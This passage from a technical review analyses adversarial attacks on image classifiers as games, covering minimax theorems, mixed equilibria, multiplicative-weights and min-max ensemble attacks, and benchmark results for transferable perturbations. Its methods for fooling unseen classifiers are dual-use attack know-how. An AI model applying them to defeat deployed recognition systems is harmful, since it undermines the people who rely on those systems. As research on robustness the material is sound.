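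The set $\Delta_\epsilon$ of all distributions that some generator within the budget can produce is convex, because the random number $z$ can include a coin flip that decides which of two generators to use. Bose and colleagues cite the convexity of the distance at this step, but the coin flip always selects one of two permitted perturbations, never a point between them, so their second assumption seems unnecessary.

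The set must also be compact, which means roughly that a sequence of ever better attacks can't converge to something outside it. When there are finitely many possible inputs, as with digital images, $\Delta_\epsilon$ is a closed and bounded set of probability tables and is therefore compact.

The last step is a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. It lets the players swap their order of moves if the payoff is concave for the maximiser and convex for the minimiser, both strategy sets are convex, and the maximiser's set is compact. The theorem also requires the payoff to be upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's strategy, which means that when a sequence of attacks converges, the limiting attack must do at least as well as the sequence did in the limit. Bose and colleagues don't check this condition, which holds automatically for finitely many inputs but can fail for continuous inputs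 if $\mathcal F$ includes classifiers with sudden jumps. The "min" in the proposition may also be a limit that no classifier reaches, as with the cubic whose loss approached zero only as $t$ grew.

The convexity assumption holds for the class of all measurable functions and for the class of all linear classifiers on fixed features. The second class includes networks with every layer frozen except the last, so the proposition covers an attacker whose surrogate retrains only its last layer.

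The proposition also covers a case that the formula for the linear solution does not. The one-input example with $\epsilon=0.9$ has an equilibrium even though $w^*=0$. The attacker shifts every input by 0.8 against its label, and the classifier keeps its weight at zero, so its loss is the same under every attack.

### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS published comments from four reviewers of the paper by Bose and colleagues. Two recommended rejection, partly because of this proof. One of them objected that the payoff is not convex in $f$ and concave in $g$ when $f$ is a deep network. The other wrote that Proposition 1 "seems to be false", because the payoff itself has to be convex, not just the class. A third reviewer found the proof sound.

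In their reply, which NeurIPS published with the reviews, the authors argued that the payoff is convex in the classifier $f$, treated as a function, because the loss is convex in the output, and that it is linear in $p_g$. This didn't satisfy either critic. The first now accepted that the payoff is convex-concave in $f$ and $p_g$, but pointed out that the proposition is about $g$, and that the map from $g$ to $p_g$ is not linear. The second saw no reason to treat $g$ and $p_g$ as interchangeable.

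The payoff is indeed not concave in the generator. For example, if a classifier is right at 0 and wrong at $-1$ and $+1$, an attack that moves the input from 0 to either $-1$ or $+1$ succeeds, but the average of the two perturbations leaves the input at 0 and fails. This doesn't refute the proposition, which only equates two optimal values. Every generator has a distribution in $\Delta_\epsilon$ and every distribution in $\Delta_\epsilon$ comes from some generator, so optimising over either gives the same values. The objection matters for training, which adjusts the generator's parameters and can get stuck where the payoff isn't concave. The reply to the objection leaves open whether training converges there.

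The objection about deep networks still applies in a different form. The payoff is convex in the network's outputs, but the set of networks with a fixed architecture is not convex. For example, a network with one input and one hidden unit computes $b+a\max(0,wx+c)$. Both $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ have this form, but their average, $|x|/2$, falls and then rises, which no function of this form can do.

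Bose and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that they have not proved the result for neural networks. In the main text, they argue that networks should come close because large ones can approximate any reasonable function. They are less careful in the abstract, where they promise an optimal generator that can attack any classifier from a hypothesis class and give an architecture as an example of such a class. The proposition does not cover the networks in their experiments. The meta-reviewer nevertheless accepted the game-theoretic results and criticized the experiments instead.

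### Letting the classifier randomise

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, remove the convexity problem by letting the classifier use a mixed strategy as well. They illustrate the need for this with three points on a line. Half of the data have label $-1$ and input 0. The other half have label $+1$ and input $-1$ or $+1$ with equal chance. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The classifier is one of

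$$f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12,\qquad f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12,$$

and its answer is the sign of its output. The payoff is the error rate, which Meunier and colleagues call the adversarial risk when an attacker has moved the inputs.

Without an attack, $f_1$ is right at 0 and $-1$ and wrong at $+1$, so its error rate is 1/4. By symmetry, $f_2$ has the same error rate. An attacker who knows the classifier is $f_1$ moves the inputs at 0 to $-1$, where $f_1$ outputs $+1$, and the inputs at $-1$ and $+1$ to 0, where it outputs $-1$. Every output is then wrong, so the adversarial risk is 1. The same is true of $f_2$, so the best fixed classifier has an adversarial risk of 1.

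Now let the classifier be $f_1$ or $f_2$ with equal probability, drawn after the attacker has chosen. The attacker can still move the inputs with label $+1$ to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But for an input at 0, the attacker has to choose between $-1$, which fools only $f_1$, and $+1$, which fools only $f_2$. Either move works half the time, so the adversarial risk is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

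An attacker who can't see the classifier faces the same problem with the roles reversed. If they always move 0 to $+1$, the error rate of $f_1$ is only 1/2, and no other fixed attack guarantees more. But an attacker who flips a coin for each input at 0 guarantees an error rate of 3/4 against both classifiers, and therefore against any mixture of them. This equals the classifier's guarantee, so the coin-flipping attacker and the even mixture are in equilibrium.

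The general theorem works with a probability distribution $\mu$ over the classifier's parameters $\theta$. The expected loss is linear in $\mu$, whatever the shape of the loss or of the class, and any two distributions over parameters have averages that are also distributions over parameters. Both convexity assumptions about the classifier therefore drop out. The attacker chooses a distribution $Q$ of attacked data from the set $\mathcal A_\epsilon$, in which every input has moved by at most $\epsilon$, possibly at random, and kept its label. Meunier and colleagues prove that this set is convex and compact, and Fan's theorem then gives strong duality, the equality of the two sides:

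$$\inf_{\mu}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\epsilon}\;\mathbb E\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\epsilon}\;\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb E\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The average is over $\theta$ drawn from $\mu$ and $(x,y)$ drawn from $Q$. The same argument covers the clean-accuracy term of Bose and colleagues, because its average over $\mu$ is also linear in $\mu$.

The loss only has to lie between zero and some fixed bound and be upper semicontinuous in the input. The 0/1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, meets these conditions for any classifier with continuous outputs, provided that an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error, so that a sequence of misclassified inputs can converge only to another misclassified input. This improves on Proposition 1, which needs a convex loss. Meunier and colleagues also prove a version for fixed classifiers with convex losses,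 but consider it of limited use because earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0/1 loss when there is an attacker.

### When the equilibrium is exact

An optimal attack always exists under these conditions, which is why the theorem has "max" on the attacker's side. The classifier's side has "inf" because a best mixture may not exist. If it doesn't, the game still has an approximate equilibrium for every tolerance $\delta>0$, in which the attacker plays an optimal attack and the classifier plays a mixture whose worst-case loss is within $\delta$ of the value.

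The equilibrium is exact if the set of parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, meaning that the loss can't jump up at the limit of a convergent sequence of parameters. The 0/1 loss generally isn't lower semicontinuous, because a sequence of classifiers that are all right about an input can converge to one with that input on its decision boundary, where the loss jumps from 0 to 1. Cross-entropy is lower semicontinuous for a network with continuous activation functions if the weights and inputs stay within fixed bounds. Bose and colleagues' game with neural networks therefore has an exact equilibrium if the weights are bounded and the surrogate can be drawn at random from many networks.

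An exact equilibrium also exists for every loss the theorem covers when the list of classifiers is finite, and Meunier and colleagues provide algorithms for finding it.

A target model is usually one fixed network rather than a random draw, but this doesn't weaken the result for the attacker. A mixture's loss is an average over its members, so against a fixed attack, at least one member has a loss no higher than the mixture's. The max-min value is therefore the same for fixed and random classifiers, and the attacker's problem is still the one that Bose and colleagues wrote down. Randomness is needed only on the min-max side, to show that no attack could guarantee more.

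How much a defender gains from mixing real networks is less clear. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) built mixtures of two networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Under a strong gradient attack that took the mixture into account, accuracy was 55%, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Meunier and colleagues later compared mixtures with adversarial training at the same budget of 8/255 and reported a gain of just over one percentage point. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the training methods and attacks differed, but the smaller one suggests that the three-point example exaggerates what a few mixed networks can achieve.

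### When fixed strategies are enough

The three-point game has no pure equilibrium if the classifier must be $f_1$ or $f_2$, but it has one if any classifier is allowed. In one such equilibrium, the attacker moves every input to 0, where half of the labels are $+1$ and half are $-1$, and the classifier always answers $-1$. Neither player can gain by switching, because every classifier has an error rate of 1/2 on these inputs and no attack can change the error rate of a classifier that ignores its input.

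Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that an equilibrium exists for two labels and the 0/1 loss when the classifier can assign any region of the input space to either label. The attacker moves the two classes, within the budget $\epsilon$, so that they overlap as much as possible, and the value of the game is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on the result. This value can be zero only if the two classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. With $\epsilon=16/255$, the attacker can make a photograph of a dog and one of a cat coincide only if they differ by at most 32 intensity levels at every pixel. That probably almost never happens in a real dataset, so the value would be near zero if the game allowed every possible classifier.

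Similar results hold for surrogate losses, which replace the error rate in training. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves that a best classifier exists for such losses and that the game has the same value whichever player moves first, again with two labels and almost no restriction on the classifier. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) presents this theorem and one for the error rate as results about a single game between an adversary and a learner. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) derives the error-rate theorem from the surrogate-loss theorem. It takes a loss that is never below the 0/1 loss and shows that the error rate of the best classifier for this loss lies between two equal bounds.

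All of these theorems assume that the attacker can move inputs without penalty. Pinot and colleagues study a game in which the attacker's payoff is the error rate minus a penalty, either for the share of inputs moved or for the average distance. Without the penalty, they describe a trivial equilibrium for two bell-shaped classes on a line, in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary and the best boundary stays where it was. With the penalty, the attacker moves only inputs that can cross the boundary. Suppose the attacker moves all the positive inputs out of a strip next to the boundary. Only negative inputs remain there, so the best classifier now labels the strip negative. This moves the boundary, and the attack is no longer optimal. They prove that this game has no pure equilibrium for any penalty weight between 0 and 1.

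From this they conclude that there is "no free lunch for transferable attacks": an attack meant for every classifier is always strictly weaker than one tailored to a single classifier. This doesn't quite follow, because a game can lack a pure equilibrium either when the two sides differ in value or when they agree but one player has no best strategy, and only the first case implies a strict gap. Their attackers also can't randomise. In the three-point game, an attacker who can't see the classifier is guaranteed 1/2 with a fixed attack and 3/4 with a random one, while an attacker who sees a fixed classifier gets 1.

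Pinot and colleagues left open whether their game has a mixed equilibrium. They proved that some mixture of classifiers beats any fixed classifier in the worst case when the attacker is penalized for the share of inputs moved, and similarly for their other penalty. In a small example they draw, an attacker can fool the ordinary classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training removes 5 of these successful attacks but creates 4 new ones, which leaves 7. An even mixture makes 6 of the original 8 attacks work only half the time and adds 3 new ones that also work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

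In some games the attacker has no reason to randomise because one attack is best whatever the defender does. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, study a fixed classifier with two labels and a defender who adds a perturbation to every input without knowing its label. If the decision boundary is flat near each input, the best attack is always to push the input straight towards the boundary. The best defence is then a shift that protects as many inputs as possible. Pal and Vidal present this defence as randomised smoothing, which adds random noise, but note that a single well-chosen shift works equally well. Their equilibrium gives no guarantee about transfer, because both players know the classifier and it never changes.

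*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that a pure equilibrium exists in a linear game with the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. At any equilibrium, the classifier gives no weight to the non-robust features, roughly those too weak to withstand a perturbation within the budget. This is also why the weight is zero in the one-input example with $\epsilon=0.9$.

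Deep networks with fixed strategies have no such structure. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) let an attacker and a network that classifies handwritten digits take turns. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.3, on pixel values from $-1$ to 1, raised the network's error rate to 98.3%. Retraining on a mixture of clean and attacked digits lowered the error rate on digits attacked that way to 1.5%. But a new attack on the retrained network succeeded again, and each attack or defence worked well mainly against the one just before it. Hamm and Mehra therefore treat the players as leader and follower, and stress that the leader's best move need not be part of an equilibrium.

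This matters when reporting an attack's strength because adversarial training addresses the min-max problem. The worst-case loss of the best adversarially trained network is therefore an upper limit on what a no-query attacker can guarantee against that network's class. With fixed networks, the guarantee may be lower, as in the three-point game, where it was 3/4 instead of 1.

### Networks of limited size

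An equilibrium in which the surrogate is drawn at random from many networks is inconvenient, because researchers usually train one. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) examines when a single pair of networks is enough. It starts from the same observation as Proposition 1, that a payoff can behave well in the functions that networks compute even if it behaves badly in their weights. An equilibrium exists if the players can use averages of networks. A limited number of networks gets within $\varepsilon$ of it, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance in the payoff, not the perturbation budget, and this number grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. One wide network can contain several small ones side by side and output their average, so Gidel and colleagues call the set of networks "almost convex".

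The resulting equilibrium holds only against smaller opponents. If each player has a network with $p$ parameters, neither can lose by much more than $\varepsilon$ to a network with about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{p/\log(\sqrt p/\varepsilon)}$$

parameters, up to constants and bounds on the weights. Even without the logarithm, a network with a hundred million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1 would be safe only against networks with around a thousand. A target model is likely to be about as large as the attacker's own networks, so this is little help in practice.

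The theorem also requires a payoff that is linear in each player's model. Cross-entropy is convex in the classifier's output but not linear, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the game of Bose and colleagues, who cite the theorem to support using networks. Gidel and colleagues tested their idea on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide soldiers among several battlefields. A single pair of small networks, with more random inputs than the theorem allows, learned to play it in a way that was hard to exploit. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple game.

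### What the attacker can count on

Let $v$ be the value of the game without the clean-accuracy term, and $g^*$ an optimal generator. The guarantee is

$$\mathbb E\big[L(f_t(g^*(x,y,z)),y)\big]\;\ge\;v\qquad\text{for every target } f_t\in\mathcal F.$$

The guarantee follows from the definition of the max-min, since the target can't do better than the best reply in its class. A generator that isn't optimal also has a guarantee, which is the F-entropy of the dataset it produces. This can be useful even when the game's value $v$ is unknown.

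This guarantee is about an average. Even when the average is high, the attack may fail on a particular photograph, which matters if the attacker can submit only one. In the three-point game, the coin flip against $f_1$ succeeds only half the time on an input at 0, although the error rate is 3/4.

The clean-accuracy term changes the guarantee. If $v_\lambda$ is the value of the game with weight $\lambda$ and $g^*$ is now optimal for that game, the same reasoning gives

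$$\mathbb E\big[L(f_t(g^*(x,y,z)),y)\big]\;\ge\;v_\lambda-\lambda\,C(f_t).$$

The more accurate the target is on the reference data, the higher the lower bound on its loss under attack. The attacker can't measure $C(f_t)$ without access to the target, but may be able to estimate it well, for instance from the accuracy its owner advertises. If the target's clean loss is the lowest in the class, the bound is at least $v$, because $v_\lambda$ is at least $v$ plus $\lambda$ times that loss.

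The three-point data show how much this can matter. The classifier $h(x)=|x|-\tfrac12$ is correct on every clean input, and $-h$ always gives the opposite answer. The table lists error rates.

| Attack | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Always $-1$ | $h$ | $-h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Every input to 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

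If the class contains only $f_1$ and $f_2$, the coin flip guarantees an error rate of 3/4, but only against classifiers in the class. Under the same attack, the classifier that always answers $-1$ has an error rate of 1/2, and $-h$ makes no errors. If the class contains every classifier, the attacker does best to move all inputs to 0, and the value falls to 1/2. One robust classifier in the class is enough to lower the value, even if no real target resembles it.

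With $\lambda=1$, the coin flip is optimal again, even against every possible classifier. For any classifier, including those in the table, the clean error rate and the error rate under the coin flip add up to 1. A target with a clean error rate of 1/4 therefore has an error rate of 3/4 under this attack, and a target with no clean errors has an error rate of 1. No attack can guarantee a larger sum, because the sums for a classifier and its opposite always add up to 2, so one of them is at most 1.

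The clean term works this well because the attack moves inputs onto clean data with the other label. It did not help against the cubic classifier in the one-input example, where the attacked inputs lay away from the clean ones. Attacked photographs also rarely coincide with clean ones of another class, so for real images the strength of the guarantee depends on how sharply the models in the class can distinguish an attacked image from a clean one nearby.

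A guaranteed level of cross-entropy loss may also fail to guarantee any errors. With $K$ labels, almost any class of networks includes one that gives each label a probability of $1/K$ on every input. Its loss is always $\ln K$, so $v$ can't exceed $\ln K$, which is about 2.30 for ten labels. But a classifier that always gives the right label a probability just above $1/K$, and splits the rest equally among the other labels, has a loss just below $\ln K$ and makes no errors. Without the clean term, a cross-entropy guarantee below $\ln K$ therefore doesn't rule out a target that is always right.

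The clean term can push the guarantee above this limit. On the three-point data with $\lambda=1$, the clean loss and the loss under the coin flip add up to at least $2\ln 2$ for every classifier, so a target with a clean loss near zero has a loss of nearly 1.39 or more under attack. Because this is above $\ln 2$, the target must make errors, but we can't tell how many, since one very confident wrong answer can account for a large part of an average loss. Guaranteeing an error rate requires the 0/1 loss as the payoff, and the theorem of Meunier and colleagues shows that the game with this payoff has a value.

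To state such a guarantee, a researcher also has to measure it. The surrogate's loss at the end of training can overstate the guarantee, because it is only an upper bound on the F-entropy. A better test is to freeze the generator, train several new surrogates from scratch on its attacked data, and report the lowest held-out loss among them, though with neural networks this can still be an overestimate. For linear classifiers on fixed features, finding the best surrogate is a convex problem, and a solver can bound how far its answer is from the true minimum.

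## Solving the game against a fixed set of surrogates

Finding the best surrogate is hard when the hypothesis class contains every network of some architecture, but easy when the opponent can only choose from a short list of trained models, such as five classifiers the attacker has downloaded. The opponent's mixed strategy is then a list of weights, one for each model, that add up to one. Meunier and colleagues proved that an exact equilibrium exists for any finite list, and the attacker can compute or approximate it.

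### Average and worst case

Suppose the attacker has two models and two perturbations. Perturbation A fools model 1 with probability 0.9 and model 2 with probability 0.2. Perturbation B fools them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6.

| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| A 30% of the time, B otherwise | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

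An ordinary ensemble attack gives every surrogate equal weight, so it picks A, which has a success rate of only 0.2 if the target is model 2. B has a slightly better worst case of 0.3, but a mixture of the two has a better worst case than either. If the attacker plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the success rate is $0.3+0.6p$ against model 1 and $0.6-0.4p$ against model 2. These are equal at $p=0.3$, which guarantees a success rate of 0.48 against either model.

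The opponent can hold the attacker to the same figure. With weight $q$ on model 1, A earns $0.2+0.7q$ and B earns $0.6-0.3q$. These are equal at $q=0.4$, so the opponent puts weight 0.4 on model 1 and 0.6 on model 2. Knowing these weights doesn't solve the attacker's problem, because A and B tie against them. An attacker who maximised the average with these weights could still choose A alone, which has a worst case of 0.2.

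The guarantee lowers average success by 0.07. An attacker who thinks the two models are equally likely targets should play A, as should one who gives model 1 any probability above 0.4. Maximising the worst case makes sense when the attacker has no basis for estimating that probability, or when a tester wants a claim that holds for each model on the list.

### Solving a table of attacks and models

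For longer lists, the attacker can use a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Let $s_{a,i}$ be the rate at which attack $a$ fools model $i$. The program is

$$\max_{p,\,v}\; v\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_a p_a s_{a,i}\ge v\ \text{ for every model } i,$$

where the probabilities $p_a$ are non-negative and add up to one. The dual program gives the opponent's weights.

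*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) solves a table like this from the defender's side. The defender picks a defended classifier, and the attacker picks an attack aimed at one defence or at several together. Each entry is the share of sampled images that the defence still classifies correctly under that attack. Mixing defences helps the defender because attacks built for one defence rarely work on another. On CIFAR-10, the average transfer rate among eight defences was 21.62%.

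Under the strongest attack in the study, the best single defence kept 45% accuracy and the solution of the game kept 63%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 11% and 24.5%. Random choice may not explain the whole gain, because the defender could also play committees of models that vote on the answer. The attacker knew every model's parameters and was missing only the outcome of the random draw, so the results are weak evidence about no-query attacks.

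Each player's guarantee holds only against the moves in the table. A new attack may push the defender below 63%. Adding a perturbation to the table can never lower the attacker's guarantee.

### Multiplicative weights

A linear program needs the list of perturbations in advance, but a photograph has far too many possible perturbations to list. The multiplicative weights method builds the list as it goes. It starts with equal weights on the models and repeats two steps:

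1. The attacker finds the best response to the current weights, meaning the single perturbation with the highest weighted success rate.
2. The opponent multiplies each model's weight by $(1-\beta)^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the rate at which that perturbation fools model $i$, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast the weights change. A model's weight falls after the attacker fools it, so the next perturbation has to fool the others. The attacker's final strategy is to draw one perturbation at random from all the rounds.

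In the two-model example with $\beta=0.5$, the opening rounds go as follows.

| Round | Weight on model 1 | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Attacker plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.49 | B |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 | A |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.50 | B |

The update from round 1 to round 2 multiplies model 1's weight by $0.5^{0.9}\approx0.54$ and model 2's by $0.5^{0.2}\approx0.87$, then rescales both. After two rounds, the attacker has played A and B once each. An even mixture of the two guarantees 0.4, twice what A guarantees alone.

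The weights never converge, because from round 2 onwards play repeats in a cycle of ten rounds. The attacker plays A in three of them, so the share of A approaches the equilibrium's 30%. The weight on model 1 averages 0.37 over the cycle, and a smaller $\beta$ would bring it closer to 0.4. The guarantee holds for the mixture, so the attacker would lose it by keeping only the last round's perturbation.

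### The attack of Perdomo and Singer

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, applied this method to adversarial examples, playing a separate game for each image. With $n$ models and payoffs between 0 and 1, they show that

$$T=\Big\lceil\frac{4\ln n}{\delta^2}\Big\rceil$$

rounds bring both players within $\delta$ of the value of the game if $\beta=\delta/2$. Whatever the weights are, a best response earns at least the value, so the average payoff over all rounds is at least the value too. The weight rule also ensures that the opponent does almost as well over all rounds as the best single model would have done in hindsight. Even that model must then have been fooled at nearly the value on average, and this average is what the final mixture achieves against it.

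The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of models, but it rises quickly as the tolerance shrinks. With five models and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound requires about 2,600 rounds. Perdomo and Singer ran 30, for which the bound allows an error of 0.46. They report that the method converges much faster in practice, so the evidence that 30 rounds are enough comes from their experiments rather than the theorem.

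The theorem also assumes that the attacker has a routine for finding a best response, which Perdomo and Singer call a best-response oracle. Most of the paper is about this step. Each combination of labels from the $n$ models corresponds to a region of the input space, and the success rate is constant within a region. With $k$ labels there are up to $k^n$ regions. For linear classifiers, every region is convex, so an exact oracle can find the nearest point in each one and keep the best point within the budget. Five classifiers with three labels give up to 243 regions, but five ImageNet networks with 1,000 labels give up to $10^{15}$, and their regions aren't convex.

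Perdomo and Singer also argue that finding a best response is NP-hard when the number of linear classifiers can grow, which means that probably no algorithm is fast in every case. However, their proof concerns hitting an exact success rate, and in the instances it constructs, the attacker can easily fool every classifier at once. Finding a best response is still NP-hard, because the problem with equal weights includes the NP-hard "densest hemisphere" problem as a special case.

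For neural networks, they approximate the oracle with 40 steps of projected gradient descent on a weighted sum of losses. Each model's loss becomes zero as soon as the perturbation fools it, so the gradient comes only from the models not yet fooled. In an attack on the averaged ensemble, a model that is already fooled continues to affect the gradient, and one that is very confident in a wrong answer can outweigh others that are still right.

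The experiments used 100 images that all models classified correctly. The ImageNet models were five standard networks, and the handwritten-digit models were five linear classifiers, each trained with a random 75% of the pixels blanked out so that they would differ. The table gives accuracy under attack, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Attack | ImageNet, mean | ImageNet, maximum | Digits, mean | Digits, maximum |
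|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on one model | 70.2% | 99% | 80% | 100% |
| Averaged ensemble | 26.2% | 55% | 31.4% | 55% |
| One response to equal weights | 16.2% | 36% | 12% | 30% |
| Multiplicative weights, approximate oracle | 15.1% | 24.2% | 34.6% | 52% |
| Multiplicative weights, exact oracle | – | – | 13.4% | 16.8% |

The mean is the average accuracy of the five models. For the maximum, the opponent picks the most accurate model for each image, and accuracy is then averaged over images. The attack on the averaged ensemble left 55 of the 100 ImageNet images correctly classified by at least one model, although each model classified only 26 correctly on average. A real target is the same model for every image, so if it is one of the five, its accuracy can't exceed the maximum and may be well below it.

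The gap between 55% and 24.2% overstates what the game contributes, because the ensemble attack used a different loss and, in its standard setting, only five steps. A fairer measure is the drop in the maximum from 36% to 24.2% when going from one response to many rounds with the same approximate oracle. On the digits, the exact oracle raises the mean slightly and cuts the maximum by almost half, the same trade-off as in the two-model example. With the approximate oracle, 30 rounds did much worse on the digits than a single exact response. Nobody has an exact oracle for ImageNet networks, so nobody knows how far 24.2% is from the best possible result.

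These results don't measure transfer, because the attacker had access to all five models. Perdomo and Singer themselves note that averaged ensembles are strong in black-box attacks, where the target is not one of the surrogates.

### One perturbation for all the models

A random mixture is awkward for an attacker who can submit only one image, and it takes many best responses to build. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, look for a single perturbation instead. In terms of the attacker's payoff $s_i(\delta)$ against each of $K$ models, their problem is

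$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\min_w\;\sum_{i=1}^K w_i s_i(\delta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^K\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2.$$

The opponent chooses the weights $w_i$, and the last term penalises it for moving away from equal weights. Without this penalty, the opponent's best reply to any perturbation is to put all the weight on the surrogate most resistant to it. The attack then fits only one surrogate at a time, and the search becomes unstable because the weight can jump between surrogates as the perturbation changes.

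With $\gamma=0$, the problem is the worst case, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the plain average. In the two-model example, B is the better choice in the penalised problem for $\gamma<1$ and A is better for $\gamma>1$. Since the attacker must commit to one of them, the best guarantee is B's 0.3 instead of the mixture's 0.48.

The algorithm alternates one gradient step on the perturbation with one on the weights, so it takes about as much computation as an ordinary ensemble attack. The proof guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, and such a point may not be a good attack.

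On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method fooled all four models at once on 90.16% of inputs, compared with 48.17% with equal weights. The perturbation budget was 0.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Accuracy under attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | All four fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| Min-max | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

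The min-max attack is about one percentage point less successful than the equal-weights attack on models A and B, but about 30 points more successful on each of the other two. It also reduces the models' mean accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 19.3% for equal weights. No attack could beat one that maximised average success on this measure, but the equal-weights attack maximises average loss, which can keep growing on models that are already fooled. Part of the improvement may come from correcting this mismatch, and a loss that stops at zero, like Perdomo and Singer's, might achieve some of it without a game.

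The improvement was largest at moderate budgets, since all methods do poorly with a very small budget and well with a very large one. It was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 17.48% averaged over several kinds of budget. These are again white-box results, measured on the same models the attacker used.

The final weights also show which surrogate is hardest to fool. In the MNIST experiment, ranking the four models by final weight gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy under the equal-weights attack.

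### When the list is wrong

That surrogate may have too much influence. If a third model is added to the two-model example, and A fools it with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.05, the opponent puts all the weight on it. The attacker's best strategy is then to play A every time, which guarantees a success rate of 0.1. The success rate against model 2 falls from 0.48 to 0.2, while the rate against the new model rises by at most five percentage points. This is the right choice if the new model resembles the likely target, but if nobody would deploy such a model, including it has greatly weakened the attack on the models that matter.

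A very poor classifier can cause even more trouble when each image is a separate game. If one surrogate answers "dog" to everything, the value of the game is zero for every picture of a dog, and the attacker has no reason to prefer one perturbation to another. Removing models with low clean accuracy fixes this case. A model can also look robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker, and the weights then shift towards that model even though the search makes no progress on it.

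The opposite mistake is to leave out a model that matters. The guarantee covers every model on the list and any random choice among them, but it doesn't cover other models, even a majority vote of listed ones. For example, suppose there are three models and three perturbations, and each perturbation fools a different model and no other. An attacker who picks a perturbation uniformly at random fools each model a third of the time, but never fools a majority vote of the three, because two of them are always right.

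### What ensemble attacks do now

Most recent work has moved from solving for worst-case weights to using more surrogates, or more varied ones, usually weighted equally. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew four of 20 pretrained networks at random at each of ten steps and averaged their outputs. They used momentum and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested the attack on eight other models, including four defended ones.

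They compared it with four more elaborate methods that use the same four networks throughout. SVRE reduces the disagreement between the networks' gradients, AdaEA weights networks by their contribution, SMER sets the weights by reinforcement learning, and CWA searches for weaknesses the networks share.

| Attack | Average success on unseen targets |
|---|---|
| Same four networks, equal weights | 72.6% |
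| Same four, CWA | 73.2% |
| Same four, AdaEA | 73.8% |
| Same four, SVRE | 79.8% |
| Same four, SMER | 80.4% |
| Random four of 20 at each step | 88.4% |
| All 20 at each step | 93.2% |

More elaborate methods of using four networks gained up to 8 percentage points, while drawing at random from 20 networks gained 16. The random draws were also faster, taking 5.9 minutes for 1,000 images against 92.9 for SMER. The comparison is unequal because the elaborate methods used only four of the 20 networks, but it suggests that an attacker with access to more models should use them before trying to optimise the weights.

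Optimising the choice of networks didn't help either. When Yang and colleagues drew two networks per step, attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time with random draws without repeats and 83.0% with an optimised selection. Attacks succeeded more often with four networks from different families (78.5%) than with four from a single family (65.6% to 76.5%). Increasing the number of available networks from 20 to 40 helped little.

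*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 200 surrogates, made by fine-tuning five networks for 40 epochs each and keeping a copy after every epoch. With a much smaller budget of 4/255, its attack had an average success rate of 80.3% against unseen convolutional networks and 42.6% against unseen transformer-type ones. With only the five original networks as surrogates, the four methods in the table above reached 48.2% to 59.6% against the convolutional networks and 19.5% to 25.3% against the transformer-type ones. A plain momentum attack with equal weights reached 55.1% and 23.2%, so reweighting brought little or no gain in this comparison.

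Using many surrogates isn't essential, though. In the same comparison, the SIA attack used only the five networks, with equal weights, and reached 82.9% and 49.2%. At each step, it distorts different parts of the image differently, which has an effect similar to changing the model.

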